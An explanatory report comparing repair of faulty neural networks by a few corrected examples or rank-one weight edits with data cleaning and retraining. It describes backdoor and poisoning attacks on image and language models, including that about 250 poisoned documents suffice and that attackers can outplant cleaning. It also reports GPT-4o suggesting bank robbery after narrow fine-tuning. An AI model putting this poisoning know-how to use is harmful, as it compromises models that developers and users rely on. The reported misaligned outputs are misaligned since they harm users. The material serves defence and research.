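# Fixing a model with very few corrected examples, compared with data cleaning and retraining

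## What does it mean to fix a model with a few corrected examples?

Few-example correction repairs a systematic fault in a trained machine-learning model using a handful of corrected inputs, sometimes just one. The older alternative is to clean the training data and retrain the model. Researchers have tried few-example correction on image classifiers, which label photos, and on language models, which produce text.

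Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, give a typical case. Their classifier recognises an agama, a kind of lizard, in an ordinary photo, but labels it a tench, a fish, when they blend a small logo into the photo. They planted this fault before training by adding the logo to one training image in a thousand and changing the label on those images to the wrong one. The trained model classified 69% of normal test photos correctly, so it seemed to work well enough, but the logo produced the planted error on 87% of test inputs, a share called the attack success rate.

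The photo with the logo is a corrupted example, the same photo without it is a cleansed example, and together they make a cleansed pair. One pair contains little information about other photos with the logo, which might show a dog, a bus or a different agama. Surprisingly, a single pair still removed most of the fault in tests by Yang and colleagues.

### How a fault gets into a network

Most current models are neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as layers of simple processing nodes, or neurons, joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of a connection is called its weight. In an image model, the first layers respond to edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces or objects.

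Training sets a network's weights by comparing its output for each photo with the photo's label and shifting each weight slightly in the direction that would bring the two closer. In training, Yang and colleagues went through all of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, 90 times. Retraining means repeating the whole process from the start, here on cleaned data. Fine-tuning means continuing from the finished weights on a smaller set of examples, usually with smaller steps. When Yang and colleagues fine-tune a model for comparison, they change only one late layer, and their step size is a hundredth of the one used at the start of training.

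This procedure doesn't distinguish good reasons for a label from bad ones. The weights come to depend on any cue in the data that helps reduce the error, and faults can enter in several ways.

An attacker can plant a backdoor, also called a Trojan, which is a fault that stays hidden until a trigger appears. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built a street-sign classifier that mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when it carried a special sticker. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights from scratch. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, while 100 were too few. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers chose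 gibberish, a mild harm, because they could measure it during training. They also fine-tuned a smaller, finished model to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger appeared, and there too the absolute number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data.

A spurious correlation is a cue that goes with the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with it, and it can arise without an attacker. In an experiment described in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers put a red square on the training photos of sheep but not of cows. When tested on photos without squares, the model frequently mistook sheep for cows. Real data contains such cues too. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) reports that about half of the benign lesions in a widely used set of skin-lesion photos appear with coloured patches, and that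 networks learn to rely on the patches. Rulers, by contrast, go with cancer, because clinicians lay them beside lesions that worry them, as *CAMEO* (2026) points out. A model that relies on cues like these often gives the right answer for a bad reason, and an ordinary accuracy score will not reveal it.

Plain labelling mistakes are also common. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that, on average, at least 3.3% of labels are wrong in the test sets of ten popular datasets. Test sets are the portion of the data that researchers hold back for grading models, but there is little reason to expect cleaner labels in the rest. Scattered mistakes probably do limited damage, since they pull the weights in different directions. Mistakes with a pattern are worse, such as when one annotator labels every agama as an iguana.

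Finally, a sound model can become faulty when someone fine-tunes it on harmful examples. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, paired them with wrong answers, and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on one field at a time. The model then behaved badly well outside that field. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, it was asked for quick ways to make money and suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Fine-tuning on correct advice did not have this effect. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment. It is a first sign that narrow examples can change a model's behaviour very broadly, a property that few-example correction tries to use to fix faults.

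The routes differ in whether the network already contains the right behaviour, which matters for any repair that uses few examples. In the logo case it does, because the network recognises the agama once the logo is gone. Yang and colleagues build on this. Their correction only has to make the network process the photo with the logo as it already processes the clean photo, so the network need not learn anything about lizards. It is less clear that a model which relied on red squares ever learned enough about sheep to recognise them without the squares. A network whose training data labelled every agama "iguana" has no correct response to restore.

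### Three remedies

Deleting bad examples does not change the weights of a model that has already trained on them. Developers therefore usually search the data for corrupted examples, remove or relabel them, and then retrain the model. For the lizard classifier, somebody would have to find the one image in a thousand with a logo and a false label. When the problem is missing data, developers have to find new examples instead. In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) mention a model that has learned to associate cows with grass. Correcting it through the data requires photos of cows on beaches and in other unlikely places, which are hard to find.

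Fine-tuning on a few corrected examples starts from the finished model. Someone takes the photo of the agama with the logo, labels it "agama", and continues training on it briefly. The label is the only information about what to correct, so training shifts whichever weights most readily raise the score for "agama" on that photo. Those may not be the weights that made the logo affect the prediction.

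Model editing changes chosen weights directly. Santurkar and colleagues start from a pair of images, with and without the troublesome feature, and adjust one layer so that its output for the troublesome region matches its output for the normal one. Their method does not use the labels. Yang and colleagues also use a rank-one edit, which adds the product of a column vector and a row vector to a layer's weight matrix. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) alters only one weight in the whole network. In language models, researchers have mostly used editing to update facts.

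*Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* notes that faults often first appear when users run the model. A user who has only the finished model may be unable to retrain it, which is a practical reason to want one of the two lighter remedies.

### Four tests of a fix

Getting the agama photo right is the least that a fix should do. Research on editing language models has settled on three measures, which *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) sets out under the names reliability, generalizability and locality. A model in use keeps changing, so a fourth belongs beside them. Applied to the logo, the tests are these:

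- The fix works on the example given. The agama with the logo comes out as an agama.
- It reaches the rest of the class. "Class" here means all inputs that set off the fault, so every photo with the logo, whatever animal or object it shows.
- It has few side effects. Photos that the model got right before, with or without a logo, stay right.
- It lasts. The correction still holds after someone trains the model further for another purpose.

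Reach and side effects are matters of degree, and researchers count them in different ways. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026), which deals with models that answer questions about medical images, uses two rates. The fix rate is the share of previously wrong answers that the edit puts right, and the flip rate is the share of previously right answers that it spoils. The paper measures both on cases at growing distance from the correction: the same question about another image, a reworded question, an image with several medical findings where the edit concerned one. Santurkar and colleagues prefer a net figure for inputs that contain the troublesome feature:

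share of errors corrected = (errors before − errors after) / errors before

The net figure is negative when a fix causes more errors than it corrects. It is handy, but it can hide the fact that a fix corrected errors on fifty photos and caused new ones on forty others, so separate rates for corrected and new errors are more informative.

Side effects are easiest to find on inputs similar to those the edit targets. Santurkar and colleagues edited a classifier to treat snowy road like ordinary road, using one altered picture of a police van. They then tested it on the 246 ImageNet test photos that contain snow, where snow might be a useful cue for recognizing objects such as skis. Accuracy on these photos fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, which means three fewer were classified correctly.

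Whether a fix lasts is the test that studies most often leave out. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, edited facts in several language models and then fine-tuned the models on unrelated material. In one run, they edited 1,000 facts in Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and 93% of the edits worked. After light fine-tuning on commonsense questions, only 50% still did. In other runs the edits held up much better, and in a few the success rate rose slightly. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that edits may be lost because they are made in one or a few layers and are often based on a single phrasing, while a model learns ordinary knowledge from many phrasings and probably stores it across many layers. Some faults also survive further training. When Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored sign classifier for another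 task, the trigger still cut accuracy on that task by 25% on average. The models and kinds of change differ, so the comparison proves little, but a repair could fade faster than the fault it covers.

A fix can do well on some tests and badly on others, as an invented example shows. A shop has a camera at the till that recognises fruit. In the training photos the lemons wore a blue sticker, so the model labels any fruit with a blue sticker a lemon. A technician photographs one lime with a sticker, labels it "lime", and fine-tunes the model until it gets that photo right. The technician then tries 100 apples, pears and oranges with stickers. The model labelled all of them lemons before the fix and now labels all of them limes, so the fix rate is zero. It also labels 95 out of 100 lemons with stickers as limes, though it got all 100 right before. It still recognises fruit without stickers as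 well as it did before, so the shop's overall accuracy barely changes and nobody notices the problem for a while. A month later the shop fine-tunes the model on photos of mangoes, and the model goes back to labelling the original lime a lemon.

### One example fits many rules

The technician meant "ignore the sticker", and the model learned "a blue sticker means lime". Both rules give the right answer on the one photo in question. The lizard photo leaves just as much open. All of the following agree with the label "agama" on the photo with the logo:

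- this photo is an agama;
- an agama with this logo is still an agama;
- anything with this logo is an agama;
- ignore this logo, on any subject;
- ignore whatever appears at that spot in the picture;
- ignore every logo.

The narrowest of these rules applies to no other photo. "Anything with this logo is an agama" replaces one backdoor with another, and "ignore whatever appears at that spot" will do harm when the animal's head is there. A developer who wants the model to stop using the logo presumably wants the fourth rule or the last, but nothing in the photo indicates that.

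Santurkar and colleagues saw the problem in CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions in words. CLIP labels various household objects "iPod" if a piece of paper with that word is stuck to them. Fine-tuning on one corrected example removed many of the errors, but in some runs the model came to link the written word "iPod" with the label of the object in the example, and in some it got worse at recognising genuine iPods. An edit that made the model treat the written word as blank paper corrected every error in their fairly small test set.

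This condition is called underspecification. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) defines a task as underspecified when several features would each allow perfect accuracy on the training set, so the data does not determine which one the model should use. The problem also occurs in full-scale training, even with millions of examples. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes models that perform almost equally well on familiar data, though some do badly in new settings. Choosing well among them requires some further criterion, and a single example leaves a far wider range of fitting rules to choose from.

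The corrected model still ends up following some rule. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) uses the term "inductive biases" for the properties of a learning algorithm that determine which of the possible models it produces. In a small correction, these include the step size and which weights are allowed to change. The starting network also matters, because a rule about the logo is easy to learn only if the network already represents the logo separately from the animal.

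A cleansed pair helps because its two photos differ only in the logo, which identifies the logo as the source of the error. It helps less if it supplies only two labels, because labelling the photo "agama" both with and without the logo is still compatible with the rule "anything with this logo is an agama". A photo of a bus with the logo, labelled "bus", would rule that out, but it would still be compatible with "ignore every logo". That broader rule suits a classifier for lizards but would ruin one that sorts delivery vans by company.

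## What do data cleaning and retraining cost, and what do they achieve?

Data cleaning and retraining require a search for bad examples and a new training run. The cost of the training run is fairly easy to estimate, but the cost of the search depends on how rare the bad examples are and how well anyone can describe them.

CIFAR-10, a standard test bed, contains 50,000 small training photos in ten classes. If an attacker has poisoned 1% of them, the developer has 500 to find. ImageNet has 1.28 million training photos, so at the lizard example's rate of one in a thousand, about 1,280 would be poisoned. Someone checking photos at random would find, on average, one poisoned photo in every 100 from CIFAR-10 or every 1,000 from ImageNet.

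A cleansed pair needs only two photos. This comparison slightly overstates the pair's advantage, because whoever makes the pair must already know that the logo causes the error. A developer who knows this could also write a program to search the training photos for the logo. The search takes a lot of work mainly when nobody knows what to look for.

### Finding suspect examples

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2021), in *Confident Learning*, look for wrong labels by comparing each label with the predictions of a model that never trained on it. The developer splits the data into, say, five parts and trains five models, each on four of the parts. Each model then gives probabilities for the photos in the part it skipped. For every class, the method works out how confident the models usually are:

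threshold for class j = average probability of j over all photos labelled j

A photo labelled "agama" becomes suspect if its probability of being an iguana exceeds the threshold for iguanas. Each class has its own threshold because models are more confident about some classes than others. Five runs, each on four fifths of the data, take as much computing as four full runs, so the search for suspect labels can take more computing than the retraining that follows, unless the developer uses a smaller model for the search.

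This works well for scattered mistakes but poorly for the systematic faults this report covers. Each of the five models trains on roughly four fifths of the photos with the logo and can learn from them that the logo means "tench". It will then tend to predict that false label for the remaining photos. The same happens if an annotator has labelled every agama as an iguana. Some attacks, such as Witches' Brew, which *Delta-Influence* (2024) considers, alter only the pictures and leave the labels correct, so there are no wrong labels to find.

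A developer who has seen the model fail can work backwards from the failure. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought to neural networks in 2017, estimate how much each training example contributed to one particular prediction. In simplified form, the score of a training example z is:

score(z) = g(failure)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here g(z) is the gradient, a list of how the error on z would change with each weight, and g(failure) is the same list for the failing photo paired with the model's wrong answer. H describes how the training error curves as the weights change together. A high score means that counting z more heavily in training would have made the wrong answer more likely. The obvious alternative is to retrain without each photo in turn, which would take 1.28 million training runs for ImageNet. Influence estimates need only one gradient per photo, about as much computation as a single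 pass through the data. But H has 100 trillion entries for a network with ten million weights, so researchers have to approximate it, which makes the scores rough.

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning for Robust DNNs*, instead examine which parts of each input the model relied on. They expect a model that has memorised a bad example to rely on odd or irrelevant features of it. They score every training example, then use a statistical model to sort the examples into a good group and a noisy one. This approach requires no assumption about what the errors look like, but the bad examples must stand out, and a trigger that works smoothly on over a thousand photos may not look odd.

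### Inspecting the candidates

Methods like these produce candidates that someone then has to check. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* used confident learning to flag doubtful labels and asked crowd workers to review them. The workers confirmed roughly half as errors.

When bad examples are rarer, a smaller proportion of the examples a detector flags are actually bad. Suppose a detector catches all 1,280 poisoned ImageNet photos and wrongly flags only 1% of the good ones. It will flag about 14,000 photos, and nine out of ten will be fine.

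In *Attribution Analysis-based Concept Alignment*, Chai, Qi and colleagues (2026) paid crowd workers $1.35 per task for this kind of work. That is equivalent to $10.65 an hour, so a task took between seven and eight minutes. The workers looked at a photo and a map of the regions the model had relied on, then wrote down which object had misled the model and which it should have used. Checking a photo for a visible logo is much quicker. At 30 seconds a photo and the same wage, checking the list of 14,000 would cost about $1,250, and checking all of ImageNet would cost about $114,000.

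For image collections of this size, cost is probably a smaller obstacle to data cleaning than the difficulty of spotting what is wrong with the images. An attacker will try to choose a trigger that reviewers overlook. For example, a clinician's ruler beside a skin lesion looks normal to a reviewer who is only checking whether the diagnosis is right.

### Deleting, relabelling or adding examples

Deleting everything on the list is simple, but it can make the model worse. Examples that contribute to a failure may also contain useful information, as Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Retaining Beneficial Information from Detrimental Data for Neural Network Repair*. The risk is greatest when the list includes accurate examples by mistake. Their method uses a set of trusted examples to separate the helpful information from the harmful, then puts the helpful part back into the model.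 When the list contained many good examples, this improved performance, while the methods they compared it with reduced it. Jin and colleagues add that cleaning may remove unusual cases and examples of small classes, which a detector can mistake for errors because the model has seen few like them.

Relabelling keeps images that deletion would discard. If a photo of an agama with a logo is labelled "tench", correcting the label gives the new model evidence that the logo does not indicate the class. However, the reviewer has to know the right label, and for medical images that requires an expert.

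When training data lacks certain examples, developers can sometimes generate them instead of searching for them. Chai and colleagues repaired a classifier that mistook an art studio for a museum because it relied on a leather bag in the picture. They collected workers' notes on 240 photos, turned the notes into instructions for an image generator, and added the most suitable of the resulting pictures to the training data. Retraining with 1,500 of these pictures raised accuracy on twelve kinds of indoor scene from 86.75% to 89.92%. Adding 1,000 images at random lowered it to 84.39%, so enlarging the dataset was not enough by itself.

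### How much cleaning improves a model

*CleanML* (2021), by Li, Rao and colleagues, tested several cleaning methods on 14 datasets with real errors. Cleaning often made no significant difference to accuracy and sometimes reduced it. Jin and colleagues report a much larger gain on CIFAR-10. After injecting wrong labels into the data, they identified the noisy examples, removed the neurons most sensitive to them and fine-tuned the network on the remaining examples. This method was about ten percentage points more accurate than standard retraining and, in some settings, took up to 47% less time. But Jin and colleagues chose how many errors to inject. They cite an estimate that about 4% of ImageNet labels are wrong or ambiguous, which leaves less to gain.

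Overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether cleaning has repaired a systematic fault. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) added a small white patch to 1% of the training photos and gave them all the same false label. Deleting the bad photos they had identified and retraining raised accuracy on photos without the patch by an average of only 0.75 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.23 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They therefore measured accuracy on photos with the patch separately, which corresponds to the test of reach in the previous section.

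### Training the model again

Many research groups can afford to retrain an image classifier. Yang and colleagues went through ImageNet 90 times, processing about 115 million photos.

Language models cost much more to train. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One run took about 15,632 Nvidia H100 chip-hours, or roughly five days on 128 chips. A $476,000 computing contract covered all the project's pretraining runs. If renting a chip cost $2.50 an hour, a single run would cost about $39,000.

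The number of arithmetic operations grows with both the size of the model and the amount of text. For these runs, O'Brien and colleagues give it as:

operations = 8.32 × number of weights × number of tokens

A model with ten times as many weights, trained on ten times as much text, needs a hundred times as much computing. If the chips are equally efficient, that is about 1.6 million chip-hours, or nearly $4 million at the same rental price. The largest commercial models probably cost far more.

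These figures cover only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. O'Brien and colleagues skipped the later stages that train the model to act as an assistant, following instructions and refusing harmful requests. A company that pretrains again has to repeat those stages as well. It also has to rerun its tests, since the retrained model may have a new fault even if the old one is gone.

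### Filtering text before training

Nobody can read all the text that a language model trains on, so developers use automatic filters. O'Brien and colleagues used 410 million documents for the main part of their training. At 30 seconds per document, a person would need 3.4 million hours to look through them.

O'Brien and colleagues built a two-stage filter to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of the training data. For the first stage, they had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on the topic, and reduced these to a list of 6,178. Any document with at least two of the terms went on to the second stage, a small language model trained to tell dangerous biology from ordinary biology. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and went straight into the training data.

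Building and running the filter took 0.83% as many operations as the training run, not counting the keyword search, which runs on ordinary processors. The complete filtering run occupied a cluster of 80 H100 chips for about a day and a half. If the whole cluster was reserved throughout, that is 18% of the chip-hours of a training run. O'Brien and colleagues took their examples of what to remove from an existing collection, whose makers reported spending more than $200,000 on it and the accompanying tests.

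The keyword list caught 98% of the test documents it was meant to catch, but it also flagged many harmless ones. On the test set that included ordinary web pages, more than half of the flagged documents were harmless. In their stricter version, O'Brien and colleagues deleted everything the list flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The average score on four tests of general ability fell only slightly, from 56.05% without filtering to 55.53% with the stricter version, and a version that used the second stage for part of the data scored 57.88%. On questions about dangerous biology that required the model to judge each answer separately, accuracy fell from 36% to 24%, about the level of guessing. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about the forbidden topic, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training.

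This is perhaps the best evidence for cleaning and retraining, but it concerns knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works less well against tendencies, such as a readiness to write abuse or comply with harmful requests. In two studies they cite, models trained on text without toxic material, and then given safety training, were sometimes easier to trick than models trained on unfiltered text. Only a small part of the training text contains precise facts about viruses, but a model can pick up rudeness or compliance from almost any part of it. Most of the faults in this report are tendencies.

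### What 250 documents mean for incomplete cleaning

A filter that catches 98% of bad documents can still fail if the remaining 2% are enough to cause the fault. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to backdoor even their largest model, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In their fine-tuning experiments, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly affected the backdoor.

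More good data, then, does not make a fixed number of bad documents harmless. The number left after cleaning is what counts:

number left = number planted × (1 − share found)

Suppose the developer wants no more than 100 poisoned documents to remain, the number at which the attack failed. The developer must then find 150 documents (60%) if the attacker planted 250, and 4,900 (98%) if the attacker planted 5,000. This attack starts to work somewhere between 100 and 250 documents, and the threshold may differ for other attacks. Whatever the threshold, the attacker can make up for better cleaning by planting more documents, and 5,000 web pages are not hard to produce.

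The keyword filter reached 98% because O'Brien and colleagues could describe what they wanted to remove and had thousands of papers as examples. A developer who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know the trigger has no such description or examples. If 250 poisoned documents were hidden in a collection as large as theirs, somebody reading at random would go through about 1.6 million documents for each poisoned one they found.

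This result calls for caution for two reasons. Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened a related backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. They did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the later training stages that turn a model into an assistant.

### When part of the bad data remains

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular training examples from a finished model. It developed mainly out of privacy law, which in the European Union gives people a right to have their data erased. In that setting, retraining without a person's records is the reference standard, because a model that never trained on them cannot contain anything learned from them. Researchers judge methods that use less compute by how closely their results resemble the retrained model.

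The standard assumes that the developer knows exactly which examples to remove. With a deletion request this is true. With poisoned data it usually isn't, and any bad examples that the developer has missed go into the new model as well. Goel and colleagues call the resulting problem corrective unlearning: removing the effect of bad data when only part of it is known. They define the known share as

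α = number of bad examples identified / number of all bad examples

and ask how large α must be before a repair works. A developer who thoroughly checks a random tenth of the data will, on average, find a tenth of the bad examples, so α is 0.1. To reach 0.8 in this way, the developer would have to check 40,000 of the 50,000 photos in CIFAR-10.

In their experiment with the white patch, retraining did not help until the researchers had removed at least 80% of the poisoned photos. There were only 500 of these, so the remaining 100, 0.2% of the training data, could keep the backdoor working. A developer could find three quarters of the poisoned photos, pay for a complete retraining and still have the backdoor. Schoepf and Foster (2024) give the same reason in *Potion* for why retraining fails, and *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) also rejects retraining as the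 standard for this setting.

Incomplete cleaning was more useful when the wrong labels had no trigger. Goel and colleagues also swapped the labels on half of the cats and half of the dogs in CIFAR-10, and retraining improved the model steadily as they removed more of the wrong labels. This is probably because the correctly labelled cats and dogs in the data counteract the mislabelled ones, whereas every remaining photo with the white patch has the same wrong label.

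One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, did remove the backdoor with only 10% of the poisoned photos known. It measures how strongly each weight affects the error on the known bad photos and on the rest of the training data, then shrinks the weights that have a much larger effect on the bad photos. The backdoor depended heavily on a few weights, some of which mattered hundreds of times more for the poisoned photos than for the others, so they were easy to identify. But the method also lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photos by almost nine percentage points, and it failed completely to fix the confusion between cats and dogs, which seems to be spread over many weights, none of which stands out.

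Since then, researchers have reduced the side effects and tried to cover more kinds of fault. Schoepf and Foster improved the dampening method, cutting the average loss of accuracy from 5.68 to 1.41 percentage points in their tests. Because a model will keep learning the fault from undiscovered bad examples, *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (2025) adds new weights, steers the fault into them and then discards them. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) doesn't use the original training data. The researchers train a model on other photos with deliberately wrong labels, record how its weights shift, and move the faulty model's weights in the opposite direction. When they applied this to a model trained on the normal version of CIFAR-100, many of the first predictions to change were for photos with wrong or doubtful labels, so the method can also help find bad examples.

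No method yet works reliably on every fault. *MUBox* (2025) tested the easier case in which the developer knows all the poisoned data, and success still varied considerably with the type of attack. One method preserved the model's accuracy with 2,500 flipped labels but not with 5,000.

Corrective unlearning needs far fewer known bad examples than cleaning does, but a bad example shows only which answer is wrong. Goel and colleagues found that this is enough when there are only two possible answers. A method that pushes the model away from the false label worked well with few known examples on lymph node scans, where the only question is whether cancer is present, although it had done poorly on photos with ten classes. A cleansed pair also includes the right answer. Goel and colleagues leave this case aside because corrected data is often unavailable, but they suggest editing the model directly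 when it is available.

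## How can one example change a rule inside a network?

A developer who has a cleansed pair can use it to rewrite weights directly. One pair can affect thousands of other photos because a layer applies the same weights to all of them. If one weight makes a logo count as evidence for "tench", lowering that weight corrects the prediction for every photo with the logo. It is hard to find a change that does this without altering the network's response to everything else.

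### A layer as a memory

Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, describe a layer as a memory that links keys to values. A key, k, is the list of numbers that enters the layer at one spot in the image. The layer's weights form a matrix W, and multiplying the key by W gives the value v, the list of numbers that the layer passes on:

v = W k

In the paper's example, a key is a list of 512 numbers, and a value is a list of 2,304 numbers that determine what appears in a small patch of the picture. A key from one image closely matches the keys at spots with similar content in other images, so changing the value the layer gives for that key also changes those spots.

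In the 1970s, Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson independently described how a matrix can act as a memory that stores values under keys, as Bau and colleagues note. The matrix can return every value exactly if all the keys are at right angles to one another, but if each key has 512 numbers, at most 512 keys can meet that condition. A trained layer handles far more keys than that, so they overlap, and changing the value for one also shifts the values for others.

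### The change that disturbs least

Suppose a layer gives the wrong value for a key k∗, and the developer wants it to give v∗. The gap is

r = v∗ − W k∗

The developer closes the gap by adding a matrix D to W. Infinitely many matrices satisfy the requirement D k∗ = r, and the best one least disturbs the layer's outputs for the keys it already handles. The matrix K holds these stored keys, one per column. Adding D shifts the output for a stored key k₁ by D k₁, and the total disturbance is the sum of the squared lengths of these shifts.

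Each row of D affects a different number in the output, so each row is a separate problem. Call the row d, and call the corresponding number in the gap g. The row must satisfy d·k∗ = g, and the disturbance it causes is

(d·k₁)² + (d·k₂)² + … = d C dᵀ, where C = K Kᵀ

The matrix C records how strong each feature is across the stored keys and which features occur together. At the minimum, no small change to d that still satisfies the condition can reduce the disturbance any further. That is only possible if the gradient of the disturbance, 2 C dᵀ, is a multiple of k∗. So d must be a multiple of C⁻¹ k∗, and the condition d·k∗ = g determines which multiple. Stacking the rows gives the whole edit:

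D = r (C⁻¹ k∗)ᵀ / (k∗ᵀ C⁻¹ k∗)

This is a rank-one edit, because it multiplies one column vector by one row vector. The desired value v∗ appears only in r. The direction, C⁻¹ k∗, depends on the keys alone. Multiplying by C⁻¹ plays down features that are common among the stored keys, so the edit works mostly through whatever is unusual about k∗. Its effect on any other key k is

D k = r × (k∗ᵀ C⁻¹ k) / (k∗ᵀ C⁻¹ k∗)

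The fraction is the share of the correction that k receives. It equals 1 for k∗ itself. Ideally, it is also close to 1 for other photos with the logo and close to 0 for photos without it.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses the same formula to change facts in language models, with C estimated from a sample of Wikipedia text.

### A network with two weights

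A network with two incoming features, "photo" and "logo", can show the difference between this edit and ordinary training. The first feature is 1 for every photo, and the second is 1 only if the photo contains the logo. The weights W = (0, 5) produce the score for "tench", so a photo scores 5 with the logo and 0 without it.

The stored keys come from 99 clean photos, each with the key (1, 0), and one photo with the logo, with the key k∗ = (1, 1). The cleansed version of that photo scores 0, so v∗ = 0 and the gap r is −5. Adding up the products of the features gives a matrix C with the rows (100, 1) and (1, 1). Multiplying C by (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is k∗, so C⁻¹ k∗ = (0, 1). The denominator k∗ᵀ C⁻¹ k∗ is 1, and the edit is

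D = −5 × (0, 1) = (0, −5)

The new weights are (0, 0). The logo no longer affects the score on any photo, and clean photos get the same scores as before.

A plain gradient correction changes each weight in proportion to the strength of its feature in the example. Both features are 1 in the photo with the logo, so both weights fall by the same amount until the score reaches 0, at (−2.5, 2.5).

| | Weights | Score of a clean photo | Score of a photo with the logo | Sum of squared changes over 100 photos |
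|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (0, 5) | 0 | 5 | |
| Rank-one edit | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Gradient correction | (−2.5, 2.5) | −2.5 | 0 | 643.75 |

Both methods correct the model's prediction for the logo photo. But the gradient correction also lowers the tench score of every clean photo, including photos of real tench, because the single example contains no information about how common each feature is. The rank-one edit gets that information from C.

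In real layers, the multiplication by W is followed by nonlinear steps that the formula ignores. Bau and colleagues therefore use the formula only for the direction C⁻¹ k∗, and find the column vector by gradient descent. A more basic limit is that the formula minimises changes in only one layer's output, and later layers can turn a small change there into a different final answer.

### Correcting a mistake by gradient descent

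The simplest way to correct one example is to take gradient steps until the model gets it right. In *Editable Neural Networks*, Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020) measured how this affects a model's other predictions. They took a CIFAR-10 classifier with an error rate of 6.3% and made 1,000 separate edits, each forcing the model to give one test photo a randomly chosen label. With plain gradient descent on all layers, an edit changed the test error rate by 3.8 percentage points on average. Adjusting the step size separately for each weight and editing only one part of the network reduced this to 1.77 points.

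Their solution is to prepare the model in advance. During training, they repeatedly make a trial edit, measure how much it changes the model's other predictions, and adjust the weights so that such edits do less damage. This reduced the average change to 0.86 points with almost no effect on the error rate before editing, though training took about two and a half times as long. They can also fine-tune a model that has already been trained to prepare it for edits. For an ImageNet classifier with an extra layer added for edits, the fine-tuning took less than 48 hours on one graphics card, and each edit took less than 150 milliseconds.

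Sinitsin and colleagues tested whether corrections spread by editing a model on each of 1,000 hard-to-classify photos, then checking its label for the most similar photo they could find in the test set. The model gave the second photo the new label about 86% of the time. This is good evidence that an edit affects more than its own example, but weaker evidence that it spreads correctly, because the measure counts every matching label, even when that label is wrong for the second photo.

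Preparation also comes too late for a developer who finds a backdoor in a finished model and has no suitable data for further training. A rank-one edit needs only a sample of inputs to compute C, and the inputs can be unlabeled.

### Rewriting an image generator

Bau and colleagues first used the rank-one edit on networks that generate images. A user selects an object in one generated image, pastes it into another, and marks a few similar places where the same change should apply. The edit takes its value from the pasted object and the keys for its direction from the marked places. One edit takes about eight seconds on a single graphics card.

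In one test, researchers replaced the domes on generated churches with pointed spires and checked 10,000 pictures. The rank-one edit changed 92% of the dome area, while fine-tuning all the weights changed 41%. The edit also altered the rest of each picture much less, with a difference score of 0.02 against 0.36. Restricting the change to one layer accounts for only part of the gain. Editing that layer without constraining the direction changed 81% of the dome area, but the difference score was 0.29. Computing the direction from one marked picture instead of several worked almost as well, at 90%.

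The edit had a smaller advantage when the goal was to make faces smile. The share of smiling faces rose from 78% to 84% with the edit and to 86% with fine-tuning, so the edit's main benefit was leaving the rest of the face unchanged.

The generator had also learned to reproduce watermarks from stock photos. Of 1,000 generated images of churches, 64 had a watermark across the middle and 26 had one at the bottom. Switching off the 30 neurons that responded most to watermarks removed all those in the middle but left six at the bottom. Switching off 60 left four and began to distort the buildings. A rank-one edit removed all the watermarks. It used ten pictures with the watermarks marked to find the direction. Its target was a single picture from which switching off neurons had removed the watermark, yet the edit also worked on pictures where that method had failed.

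### Carrying a correction to other classes

Santurkar and colleagues adapted the method to classifiers. They take k∗ from the chosen layer's input for the altered photo and v∗ from its output for the original photo. In their snow edit, k∗ comes from a police van on a snowy road and v∗ from the same van on an ordinary road. The edit uses no label, so it isn't tied to police vans in particular. Afterward, later layers receive much the same signal for snow as for asphalt, whatever vehicle is on it.

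This edit was tested on real photos of seven other classes in snow, including school buses, fire engines and motor scooters, with about 20 photos for most classes. It reduced errors in several classes, but fine-tuning on the same altered picture did not help.

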